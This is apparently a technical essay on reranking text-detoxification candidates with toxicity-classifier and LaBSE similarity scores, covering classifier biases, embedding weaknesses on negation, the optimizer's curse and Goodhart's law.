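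Training a classifier to find implied hate can make it flag more harmless text. *SLAyiNG* (2025) describes a collection of queer slang whose examples had all been judged harmless, so every flag is a false alarm. A filter trained on ordinary toxic comments flagged 7.81 percent of the examples, while a model trained on ToxiGen flagged 31.16 percent. The two classifiers also differ in design, so the training data may not explain the whole gap. Both gave their highest scores to examples with reclaimed slurs.

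False alarms also vary with dialect. In a sample of tweets, Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective scored 27.9 percent of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, against 15.4 percent in what they call White-aligned English. This alone doesn't prove bias, because the tweets may have differed in content. When they had a language model continue tweets of both kinds, Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations for 72 percent of the African-American English prompts and 59 percent of the others. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations nearly the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. The human comparison had only 100 samples per dialect and used a different measure, but it suggests that Perspective overstated any real difference in toxicity.

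Such biases can change what a reranker selects. Suppose the source is "My gay neighbour is a damn good cook." One candidate replaces "damn" with "very" and has an STA of 0.80 and a SIM of 0.93. Another also drops "gay" and has an STA of 0.98 and a SIM of 0.86. With these invented scores, a reranker that multiplies STA by SIM selects the second, by 0.84 to 0.74, even though it omits an inoffensive fact about the neighbour.

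### Differences between languages

The TextDetox classifier performs far better in some languages than in others. TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 15 Languages* (2025) reports the F1 scores in the first column below. TextDetox trained a second classifier on the same dataset, starting from a version of XLM-R adapted to Twitter posts.

| Language | XLM-R | Twitter version |
|---|---|---|
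| Hindi | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| English | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Chinese | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| German | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Italian | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Tatar | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Amharic | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.50 on an evenly split test set, so the main classifier does little better than chance in Amharic and Tatar. A reranker using it in those languages would choose partly at random with respect to toxicity. The labels alone don't explain the low scores, since the other classifier did better in both languages on the same data. But that classifier did much worse than the main one in Hindi and Chinese, so neither is better in every language.

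Perspective also scores equivalent text differently across languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test by Ghosh and colleagues (2021) in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Another study they cite found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. This may explain part of the difference between the German and French sources in SynthDetoxM, whose average STAs on Perspective were 0.39 and 0.58, though the German comments may also have been ruder.

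### The end of Perspective

Much of this evidence concerns Perspective, a service that Google's Jigsaw unit is about to close. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool.

The closure affects several detoxification datasets. In 2025, Dementieva and colleagues took some of the candidate sentences for their French test data from a Reddit collection, keeping those that Perspective scored at 50 or more out of 100. They also used Perspective to filter Italian tweets. Moskovskiy and colleagues used it to score French text for toxicity because their usual classifier didn't cover the language. These datasets will remain usable, but nobody will be able to score new French rewrites on the same scale or repeat the original filtering.

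Perspective measurements were already difficult to repeat, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users fixed versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of about 100,000 sentence openings, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. This cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. To preserve some record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

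The available replacements also have problems. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it inherits their definition of toxicity. Newer open models such as Llama Guard take a written policy along with the text. This lets the user specify whether quotations or friendly swearing should count, but the user has to write a good policy and keep a record of it. General language models can also act as judges, but *When to Invoke* (2026) describes them as still prone to bias when a text mentions demographic groups. Surana and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4o, now an old model, often misread hateful metaphors and Llama Guard often classified them as harmless.

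### What human raters said after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues, then at DeepMind, studied what happens when developers push a toxicity score very low. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and tried three ways of making it less toxic. The first removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. The second steered the model's internal state while it wrote. The third, which is similar to reranking, generated up to four continuations of a prompt and scored them with a separate BERT classifier. It returned the first continuation that scored below 0.01 or, if none did, the lowest-scoring of the four.

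All three methods reduced Perspective's scores. With non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 outputs scored above 0.5 fell from 0.44 to 0.05 when the classifier chose among four samples, and to 0.01 when the strictest data filter was added. Human raters also found the output less toxic on average, so the improvement was real.

Welbl and colleagues collected 300 continuations per setting, including extra high-scoring ones, and had at least three people rate each. After strong detoxification, most texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic according to the raters. These included an advertisement for a course on double bass and bassoon, which scored 0.95, and a review of music software called "Idiot B+", which scored 0.81. Among outputs scoring above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1 percent for the original model to 30.2 percent after the strictest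 data filtering. In a rough check of 50 continuations, one researcher judged 32 percent to be false alarms, 34 percent unclear and 34 percent toxic.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of toxic texts and 2 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 90 of them and 18 harmless texts, so 83 percent of its flags are right. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic texts, it flags 9 of them and about 20 harmless ones, so only 31 percent of its flags are right. The classifier's error rates have not changed, but lowering the score further now mostly means avoiding harmless texts that it flags by mistake.

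Detoxification also made the model worse at predicting text about or by some minority groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this by the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts a text badly. The original model had almost the same loss on sentences about male and female actors, but filtering the training data raised the loss for both, and more for women. Among the ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. It also rose more for African-American English than for White-aligned English. Welbl and colleagues say this dialect result agrees with *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), which tested detoxified models on harmless tweets with identity terms or features of African-American English.

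Those losses come from filtering the training data, and reranking looks much safer by the same measure. Choosing the best of four samples raised the loss per token (a word or word fragment) by at most 0.13 for any of the six groups tested. But Welbl and colleagues also prove that this measure can miss severe bias. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token of an n-token text by no more than

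−(ln ε) / n

When ε is one in a hundred million and n is 100, the limit is 0.18, so a filter could reject nearly every text about women and still raise the loss only slightly. Finding out whether a reranker removes harmless mentions of a group requires reading the texts it selects.

### Test accuracy and the winning candidate

A classifier's accuracy on a random test set is an average over many texts, while a reranker returns only the candidate with the highest product of STA and SIM. Suppose a source text has ten candidate rewrites. Seven still contain profanity, and the classifier gives them low STAs. Two are faithful and inoffensive, each with an STA of 0.97 and a SIM of 0.84. The last expresses the same insult in polite words. It also has an STA of 0.97, but its SIM is 0.91 because it changed less. The reranker therefore selects the insult, even though the classifier scored the other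 nine candidates correctly.

The test texts also differ from the candidates. In a collection of online posts, many toxic texts contain profanity and many neutral ones were never insults, so a classifier can do well mainly by recognising rude words. Ukrainian may be an extreme case. No labelled collection existed, so Dementieva and colleagues searched tweets for words on an obscenity list to find toxic sentences for rewriting. The classifier's Ukrainian data also comes from tweets that the organisers labelled. If they used the same list, the classifier's F1 of 0.96 in Ukrainian mostly shows that it learned to recognise the words on that list. A detoxification model is trained to remove such words, so its offensive candidates will more often be insults without rude words.

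Welbl and colleagues' BERT classifier shows how much results on comments and on generated text can differ. It correctly classified 96.8 percent of the comments in its validation set. On text from the unmodified language model, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human toxicity ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. Accuracy and rank correlation are different measures, so the lower number isn't a direct loss of accuracy. The correlation was 0.43 when the classifier was used to choose among samples from the most heavily filtered model. It was 0.62 when the classifier was used to choose among the original model's samples, so selection alone doesn't explain the fall.

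For TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 9 languages* (2024), the organisers set aside a fifth of the data and measured an overall F1 of 0.87 on it. They then trained the released model on all the data, including that fifth. This is a common way to make full use of a small dataset, but any further test of the released model requires new texts.

Bhan and colleagues build their detoxifier around the classifier, searching for the smallest edit that changes its label from toxic to non-toxic. In one of their examples, the method replaces a swear word with "hell" but also changes "you" to "they", which alters who the sentence is about. They add a step to undo unnecessary changes of this kind, and in their human evaluation the method preserved meaning better than older ones. Searching against a classifier can therefore produce good rewrites, but human readers have to confirm that they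 are good, because the search only counts an edit as successful if it passes the classifier.

### The case for detecting profanity

Developers of detoxification systems can reply that many of these failures lie outside their task, which in TextDetox is to remove vulgar and profane wording. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) calls explicit toxicity relatively easy to detect, even with keywords. The classifier's F1 is above 0.90 in English, Russian, Ukrainian, Hindi, Chinese and French. A score that misses polite insults may be good enough for a forum that only needs swearing removed.

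The competition's human evaluation partly supports this view. In 2024, evaluators saw each source and its rewrite side by side and chose the more offensive one. The rewrite got full marks if they chose the source. "You're not bright enough to understand this report" is still an insult, but it would probably get full marks as a rewrite of "You're too damn stupid to understand this report" because it is less offensive.

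The instructions for the human-written rewrites were stricter. Annotators had to check whether the rewrite itself was offensive, and the polite insult would probably fail that check. In some languages, the task also covers more than profanity. For Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, Dementieva and colleagues took their 2025 test sentences from posts labelled covertly or overtly aggressive. The classifier's F1 in Hinglish is 0.61.

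## What embedding similarity measures

SynthDetoxM, SmurfCat, MetaDetox and Tatoxa all use LaBSE to compute the similarity score, the other factor in the product. LaBSE is an encoder (a model that turns sentences into embeddings) that Google researchers built for matching translations.

### How LaBSE learned to compare sentences

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, describe how they trained LaBSE on six billion pairs from the web, each consisting of a sentence and its translation. Training works through batches of 4,096 pairs. For each sentence xᵢ in a batch, the model should give its translation yᵢ a higher similarity than any of the other 4,095 translations. With N as the batch size, the quantity to minimise is

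−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ e^(φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − m) / (e^(φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − m) + Σₙ≠ᵢ e^(φ(xᵢ, yₙ))) ]

Here φ is the cosine multiplied by a constant. The margin m, set at 0.3, is subtracted only from the true translation's score, so the true translation has to score clearly higher than the alternatives. A second term does the same in the other direction. Without the margin, the model found the right translation in a large collection of United Nations documents only about 60 percent of the time, while the finished LaBSE averaged 89.5 percent.

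The other translations in a batch come from other pairs, so most of them are about something else. Suppose xᵢ is the French for "The shop is open on Sunday." The right translation will score higher than sentences about football or tax law even if the embedding carries little information about the word "open". "The shop is not open on Sunday" would be much harder to distinguish from the right translation, but it is unlikely to be in the same batch, and the formula has no term for sentences outside the batch. Training therefore pushes a sentence and its negation apart only indirectly, because good translations keep the "not". Some encoders also train on hard negatives, which are wrong answers chosen because they are close to the right one. Feng and colleagues tried this, found no additional gain and left it out of LaBSE.

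LaBSE is better at recognising a full match than at grading a partial one. On a standard English test, people rate pairs of sentences from 0 for unrelated to 5 for equivalent. LaBSE's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.728, against 0.825 for an earlier multilingual encoder and 0.792 for SentenceBERT. Feng and colleagues suspect that training on translation pairs caused this. When they used LaBSE to find new translations on the web, they kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6, and a sample suggested that these were likely to be translations or partial translations. A sentence with a clause missing can therefore still score well. This matters in reranking because most candidates are partial matches, and the selection rule has to rank them against each other.

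### Whether the cosine is arbitrary

A well-known objection to cosine similarity applies to other models but not, in its original form, to LaBSE. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus analyse models that predict, for example, how much a user will like a film from the dot product of two embeddings. If two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first number by 3 in every film's embedding and dividing it by 3 in every user's leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the two films' embeddings become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8. Under one common training objective, both versions are equally good, so the cosine between the films depends on which one training happens to produce.

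Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems, and suggested training on the cosine itself as one remedy. Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that many modern encoders already do this. If training fixes the length of every embedding at 1, stretching one coordinate breaks the constraint, so the ambiguity disappears except in special cases. LaBSE is one of these encoders, because Feng and colleagues scale each embedding to length 1 before computing the loss.

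The proof doesn't establish Bouhsine's further claim that the cosines of such encoders reflect genuine relationships of meaning. Training determines LaBSE's cosine by what helps match translations, and a detoxifier may need a cosine that measures something else.

### Four kinds of "same meaning"

Two sentences can be about the same topic, share most of their words, entail each other or perform the same speech act. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) treats two sentences as paraphrases if each entails the other. A speech act is what someone does by saying something, such as accusing, asking or thanking.

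The differences show up when a sentence changes slightly. Take the source "Your lazy manager owes the cleaners 300 pounds, and everyone knows it."

| Change | New sentence | Source words kept | Mutual entailment | Speech act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Your lazy manager doesn't owe the cleaners 300 pounds, and everyone knows it." | 11 of 12 | No | Clears the manager of the debt |
| Antonym | "Your hard-working manager owes the cleaners 300 pounds, and everyone knows it." | 11 of 12 | No | Same accusation, with praise in place of the insult |
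| Swapped roles | "The cleaners owe your lazy manager 300 pounds, and everyone knows it." | 11 of 12 | No | Accuses the cleaners |
| Number | "Your lazy manager owes the cleaners 900 pounds, and everyone knows it." | 11 of 12 | No | Same accusation, larger sum |
| Dropped clause | "Your lazy manager owes the cleaners 300 pounds." | 8 of 12 | One way only | Same accusation |
| Paraphrase | "It's common knowledge that your idle boss hasn't paid the cleaning staff the 300 pounds they're due." | 4 of 12 | Yes | Same accusation |

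Every row has the same topic, so a score that tracked only the topic could not separate them. A score that counted shared words would rank the paraphrase last, although it is the only sentence that keeps the full meaning. The antonym is a particular risk in detoxification because it replaces the insult with its opposite, which should lower the toxicity score while leaving nearly all the wording in place.

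### Credit for new words

The main reason to use embeddings is that they can recognize paraphrases. BLEU, for many years the standard automatic measure of translation quality, counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human translation, so a correct synonym gets no credit. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) compared BLEU with the cosine similarity from a small encoder they had trained on English paraphrases. They used five years of test sets in which people had rated sentence pairs for similarity in meaning. The cosine's correlation with the ratings was higher than BLEU's every year, by 0.11 to 0.23.

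Wieting and colleagues then trained systems to translate into English, rewarding them with either BLEU or a score based on the cosine. Human judges gave the cosine-trained systems the highest scores for Czech, German and Russian, though not for Turkish. Embedding similarity can therefore be a better target than word overlap even when a system is trained directly on it.

Dementieva and colleagues report a similar contrast from Hebrew detoxification. Two annotators independently corrected 100 machine-written rewrites. The average similarity between their corrections was 0.89 and 0.94 by two BERT encoders, but 0.65 and 0.69 by two older measures based on counting pieces of text. Dementieva and colleagues take this as agreement on meaning despite different wording. The evidence is weaker than it looks because no scores are given for unrelated sentences, and some encoders give high cosines to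 almost any pair. Parupudi found this where embeddings are concentrated in a few directions.

### Tests with small changes of meaning

An encoder must give paraphrases high similarity scores and give lower scores to sentences that add a negation or swap roles. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 encoders and more than 275 languages. The method turns an English sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph and generates a new sentence from it. The encoder passes if it places a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the altered version. Random guessing would pass half the time.

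LaBSE came at or near the top on all three of Michail and colleagues' text collections, although no encoder was always right. Negation was the easiest change to detect. Swapped roles, antonyms and more general words (such as "bird" for "penguin") were harder. In one collection, accuracy was 16 percent lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. Michail and colleagues say LaBSE was trained with hard negatives, but the LaBSE paper contradicts this, so hard-negative training can't explain LaBSE's good result.

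Two more studies find that LaBSE's embeddings respond to small changes. In *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025), LaBSE picked the true translation over misleading alternatives written by a language model about 94 percent of the time in one group of tests and 92 percent in another. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted either "not" or a harmless article at random places in English and Dutch sentences, then compared the resulting cosines. They measured how much the cosines for the two kinds of insertion overlapped, from 0 for completely separate ranges to 1 for the same range. LaBSE's overlap was between 0.20 and 0.56. It was the lowest of any model on the English texts, but it grew when the test included longer sentences from the same source.

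*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found much worse results in a working system. The system compared a rewritten instruction with the original and was supposed to raise an alarm if their cosine fell below 0.60, but none of 56 changes that broke the meaning set it off. Replacing "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug", in an instruction about participants with chest tightness, gave a cosine of 0.96. The table shows how often the cosine ranked a faithful rewrite above a broken one in two sets of examples; chance is 0.50.

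| Change | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The two sets had only 15 faithful rewrites between them, and the system used an encoder from Nomic, so these values may not hold for LaBSE, but the explanation for them is more general. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing nearly all of its words. In Frias's data, a reversal and its original shared about 72 percent of their combined vocabulary, while a faithful restatement and its original shared only about 6 percent. Across nine encoder set-ups and 20 originals, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons.

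When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase higher 79 to 90 percent of the time. Their embeddings carry information about reversals, but a large difference in wording can outweigh it.

This helps to explain why LaBSE can do well in *ALEE* and still rank rewrites badly. In *ALEE*, the altered sentence competes with the exact original, while in reranking it competes with rewrites that had to change some words to remove the toxicity. Suppose the source is "Don't let that damn idiot near the sound desk" and the candidates are "Let him near the sound desk" and "Please keep him away from the audio equipment." Neither candidate contains a rude word, and the first shares more wording with the source even though it reverses the instruction. Frias's results suggest that the first could get the higher similarity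 score, though confirming this would require a test with LaBSE.

Long sentences make such errors easier to miss. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from another encoder, SONAR, using a 44-word sentence about funding that "may be available". Adding "very well" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original sentence, while negating it gave 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes text encoders in general as similarly insensitive to negation and antonyms, and tries to reduce the problem by training them further on examples from a language model.

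### Similarity to a toxic source

Even with a better encoder, there would be a more basic conflict between removing toxicity and staying similar to the source. Because SIM compares each candidate with the toxic source, a real rewrite almost always scores below a verbatim copy. The drop should be small if the toxic word only adds emphasis, since "What the fuck is this about?" and "What is this about?" mean the same thing. But removing an insult that carries meaning loses some of that meaning, so an accurate encoder should lower the score.

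Moskovskiy and colleagues reported that similarity and non-toxicity moved in opposite directions. They trained a model on SynthDetoxM, then trained it further on 400 human-written pairs per language.

| Language | SIM before | SIM after | STA before | STA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.899 | 0.954 | 0.728 | 0.615 |
| Russian | 0.839 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.815 |
| Spanish | 0.861 | 0.907 | 0.864 | 0.681 |

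Similarity rose and STA fell in all three languages. The most likely explanation is that the model had begun to edit less, so it kept more of both the content and the toxicity.

Good human rewrites also depart from their sources. Dementieva and colleagues had a language model rate how well 600 human rewrites in French preserved the content. It rated only 10.8 percent as having the same content, 61.6 percent as having a slight change in tone, and 24.3 percent as having less emotional intensity. A detoxifier is meant to make those changes, but any similarity score that responds to tone will penalise them.

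In 2025, Dementieva and colleagues revised the competition's similarity score to take account of the human rewrite as well:

w × cos(source, output) + (1 − w) × cos(output, human rewrite)

The revised score gives weight w, between 0 and 1, to the cosine with the source and weight 1 − w to the cosine with the human rewrite. If the human rewrite has a cosine of c with the source, a copy of the source scores w + (1 − w)c and the human rewrite scores wc + (1 − w). The human rewrite scores higher only if w is below 0.5. At 0.5 the two tie, and both get 0.9 when c = 0.8. A reranker can compute only the cosine with the source.

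### When the insult is the message

In one pair from Moskovskiy and colleagues' paper, the Russian source means roughly "I'm a man and you're shit," and the rewrite means "I'm a man, and you're wrong." Both sentences have the same topic and put someone down, though the rewrite is milder. But neither entails the other, because a person the speaker despises may still be right. The rewrite deserves a fairly high score if similarity means performing the same speech act, but a low one if it means mutual entailment.

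The right standard depends on the purpose. If a forum wants to keep a discussion going, "you're wrong" is a useful rewrite because it lets the writer object without abuse. But if a moderator publishes it under the writer's name, it attributes a claim to someone who never made it. Entailment is the safer standard there, though it leaves a pure insult with no acceptable rewrite. LaBSE's cosine can't determine which standard to use, because it combines topic, wording and meaning into one number and doesn't separate out the part of the message that should be kept.

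For the French data, Dementieva and colleagues asked a language model to discard sentences that nobody could detoxify without drastically changing the content. It discarded about half of the highly toxic sentences and 22 percent of the milder ones. Every polite candidate for such a sentence should arguably get a low similarity score, and the best choice is to output none of them.

A rewrite can also stay on topic but change the speech act. In their instructions to a language model for Hebrew, Dementieva and colleagues listed unsolicited advice among the examples of what to avoid. "You should calm down before posting about the manager" is polite and on topic, but it lectures the writer instead of expressing their complaint.

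### Repetition and foreign words

A candidate can match the source closely and still be badly written. When Wieting and colleagues first used embedding similarity alone as a training reward, nothing stopped their systems from learning to write long sentences, often with repeated words. Their encoder averages the embeddings of word fragments, so saying everything twice leaves the average unchanged. They then tried penalising only outputs that were longer than the human translation, but this favoured short ones. The final version penalises a difference in either direction:

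reward = SIM × LP^0.25, where LP = e^(1 − max(|r|, |h|) / min(|r|, |h|))

Here |r| is the length of the human translation and |h| is the length of the output. If the human translation has 10 word fragments and the output has 15, LP is 0.61 and the reward is 0.88 times the similarity. Repetition remained a significant problem in Turkish, where the systems started with the lowest BLEU scores.

LaBSE doesn't average word fragments this way, and reranking doesn't train a generator to exploit the score, so the same failure may be rarer in detoxification. But the product of STA and SIM has no term for length or repetition. Adding a length penalty like the one used in translation could penalize good rewrites, because removing profanity often shortens a sentence.

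LaBSE similarity is more likely to miss words from the wrong language, because LaBSE is trained to ignore differences between languages. In *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), the LaBSE similarity between Latin and Cyrillic versions of the same Serbian sentence was above 0.95, higher than between paraphrases.

Moskovskiy and colleagues noticed Chinese text in Qwen's rewrites and concluded that strict reranking and filtering were necessary, but reranking by the product of the two scores may do little about it. If a German rewrite contains one Chinese word with the right meaning, its embedding could be almost the same as that of the all-German version. An inoffensive Chinese word also contains nothing for a multilingual toxicity classifier to flag. This is an inference from how LaBSE was trained, since Moskovskiy and colleagues don't report scores for the mixed sentences.

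Embedding similarity is probably also insensitive to changes of alphabet. Dementieva and colleagues told their Tatar annotators to preserve the original spelling, so a text written only in Russian letters had to stay that way. A candidate that switched to Tatar letters would break that instruction, but its similarity score would change little.

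## Why choosing from more candidates magnifies the scores' errors

Both scores are wrong for some candidates. If a system wrote only one rewrite per sentence, a scoring error would not change what the user reads. A reranker uses the scores to choose among candidates, so a candidate whose score is too high is more likely to become the output, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such a candidate.

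### The optimizer's curse

One can split a candidate's proxy score into its true quality and an error:

S = Q + E

S is the score, Q is the true quality on the same scale, and E is the difference between them. The product score is easiest to work with in logarithms, where S is log STA + log SIM and E combines the errors in both terms.

Suppose the score is unbiased, so its error averages zero for any candidate picked without looking at the scores. The winner's error still tends to be positive, because a candidate whose score is too high is more likely to win. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis. When an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that project turns out, on average, to be worth less than estimated.

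Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the highest-scoring candidate w and the truly best candidate b. Then

S(w) − Q(w) ≥ S(b) − Q(b)

because w scores at least as high as b and is no better. The right-hand side is b's error. Which candidate is truly best doesn't depend on the scores, so b's error averages zero, and w's average error can't be lower than that.

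Smith and Winkler calculated the size of the effect for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the winning score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and by 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.71 for 180 options.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ in quality, because the best one then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original paper, which had overstated how quickly it weakens. For three options spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not 0.22 as first printed, and the best option wins 73 percent of the time. Candidates from one detoxification model are often close in quality, so the curse is stronger for them.

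Errors that all candidates share do less harm. If a source mentions a minority group and the classifier therefore halves the STA of every candidate, the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. At least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time if the errors are independent, but 50 percent of the time if they always agree, in which case taking the maximum adds no bias. Errors are dangerous for a reranker when they differ between candidates for the same source, such as the effect of a misspelling that only one candidate contains.

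Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one expected before seeing it, and to shrink noisier estimates more. If every candidate's score is equally noisy and the prior expectation is the same for all, this changes the scores but not their order, so the developer gets a more realistic idea of the output's quality but the reranker still picks the same candidate. Researchers often skip this correction. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of the journal *Management Science*, and 53 of them estimated the chosen policy's benefit by a method that has this bias.

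### When quality and error are both normal

An inflated score doesn't mean that selection has failed. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Given a candidate's score s, the average quality is

E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's apparent gain over an average candidate is error.

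The other half of the winner's score reflects true quality, which also grows with the pool. The winner's true quality averages 0.82 with five candidates, 1.23 with fifteen and 1.92 with 180. Choosing by a perfect score would raise these averages to 1.16, 1.74 and 2.71, so the noisy score achieves about 71 percent of the possible gain. More candidates always help in this model, although each doubling helps less than the one before.

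The fraction of the gain that is real depends on the pool as well as on the scorer. If the standard deviation of the candidates' quality is half that of the error, Var(Q) is a quarter of Var(E) and one fifth of the gain is real. A classifier that ranks a mixture of profane and clean rewrites well can therefore rank poorly when none of the rewrites contain profanity, even if its errors are no larger there.

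### A rare candidate that beats every good one

In the normal model, the error is noise unrelated to quality. The polite insult "You're not bright enough to understand this report" is a counterexample, because the same wording makes it a bad rewrite and gives it a high STA.

Suppose that 1 percent of a generator's candidates are exploits of this kind, and that each of them outscores every good candidate. The pool needs to contain only one for the reranker to choose badly. If the candidates are independent draws, the probability of that is

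1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 4.9 percent for five candidates, the number SmurfCat scores; 14 percent for fifteen, the number MetaDetox generates; and 84 percent for 180, the number Tatoxa generates. These percentages are not estimates for the three systems, because nobody has measured their exploit rates and MetaDetox divides its fifteen candidates into groups.

The table uses the normal model with such exploits added. Quality is in standard deviations from the average good candidate, and every exploit has a quality of −3.

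| Candidates | Winner's quality without exploits | Chance that an exploit wins | Average quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 4.9% | 0.64 |
| 15 | 1.23 | 14% | 0.64 |
| 180 | 1.92 | 84% | −2.19 |

Average quality peaks at 0.70 with nine candidates. The winner's score keeps rising up to 180 candidates and beyond, so someone who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

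A developer who wants to know what the reranker does has to read its winners, because a sample of the generator's output would probably not reveal the problem. Fifty random candidates contain no exploit 61 percent of the time, whereas fifty winners from pools of 180 would include about 42 exploits.

The benefit of extra candidates also levels off sooner than the risk. If half of a generator's rewrites are acceptable, five draws include at least one acceptable rewrite 97 percent of the time, and fifteen draws almost always do. Further candidates may improve the wording slightly, but they barely raise the chance of having an acceptable rewrite to choose, while the chance of drawing an exploit is still growing.

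The figure of 84 percent assumes the same exploit rate for every source sentence. If exploits instead make up 20 percent of the candidates for one source in twenty and never occur for the others, the overall rate is still 1 percent, but even a pool of 180 produces a bad winner for only 5 percent of sources. For a given overall rate, the share of sources with a bad winner is highest when exploits are spread evenly. Implied insults probably fall between these two cases, since they are likely among the candidates for a source that insults someone's intelligence but not for one that merely swears about the weather.

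### How far selection moves the output

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a system's outputs and the unselected model's is a common measure of how strongly the system selects. It is the average, over the selecting system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made each output. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural, and the KL is 0 if the two systems are identical.

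For best-of-n the calculation needs only the ranks of the scores. Let u be a candidate's percentile among everything the generator writes for that source, as a number between 0 and 1. A random candidate's u is uniform, with a density of 1. The winner's u is below some value only if all n candidates are below it, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average logarithm of that density for the winner:

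KL = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the winner. The result is 0.81 nats for five candidates, 1.77 for fifteen and 4.20 for 180.

This derivation assumes independent draws and no tied scores. If the generator often repeats itself, or different outputs tie, the formula gives only an upper bound. For example, if a generator writes one of two sentences with equal probability, selection can at most make one of them certain, so the KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, for any n. Rewrites of short sentences often repeat, so 180 draws may behave like a much smaller pool. The formula doesn't apply to SmurfCat, because diverse beam search doesn't draw its candidates independently. Tatoxa's candidates come from three adapters, 60 from each, so 4.20 is only a rough estimate for it.

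KL measures how much the output distribution has changed, whether for better or worse. In the example where 1 percent of candidates are exploits, raising their share of the winners to 84 percent requires a KL of at least 3.4 nats. Selecting with a perfect score could produce the same 3.4 nats of change by making excellent rewrites more common.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms this law covers into four kinds.

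| Kind | Mechanism | Example in detoxification |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a noisy score also selects for the noise | Of two equally good rewrites, the one with luckier wording wins |
| Extremal | Selection reaches unusual cases, where the score no longer tracks quality | Polite insults, rare in the classifier's training data, fill the top ranks |
| Causal | Someone acts on the score or its causes in a way that breaks the link with quality | A developer adds "please" to every rewrite because polite texts score well |
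| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A user spells a slur so that the classifier misses it |

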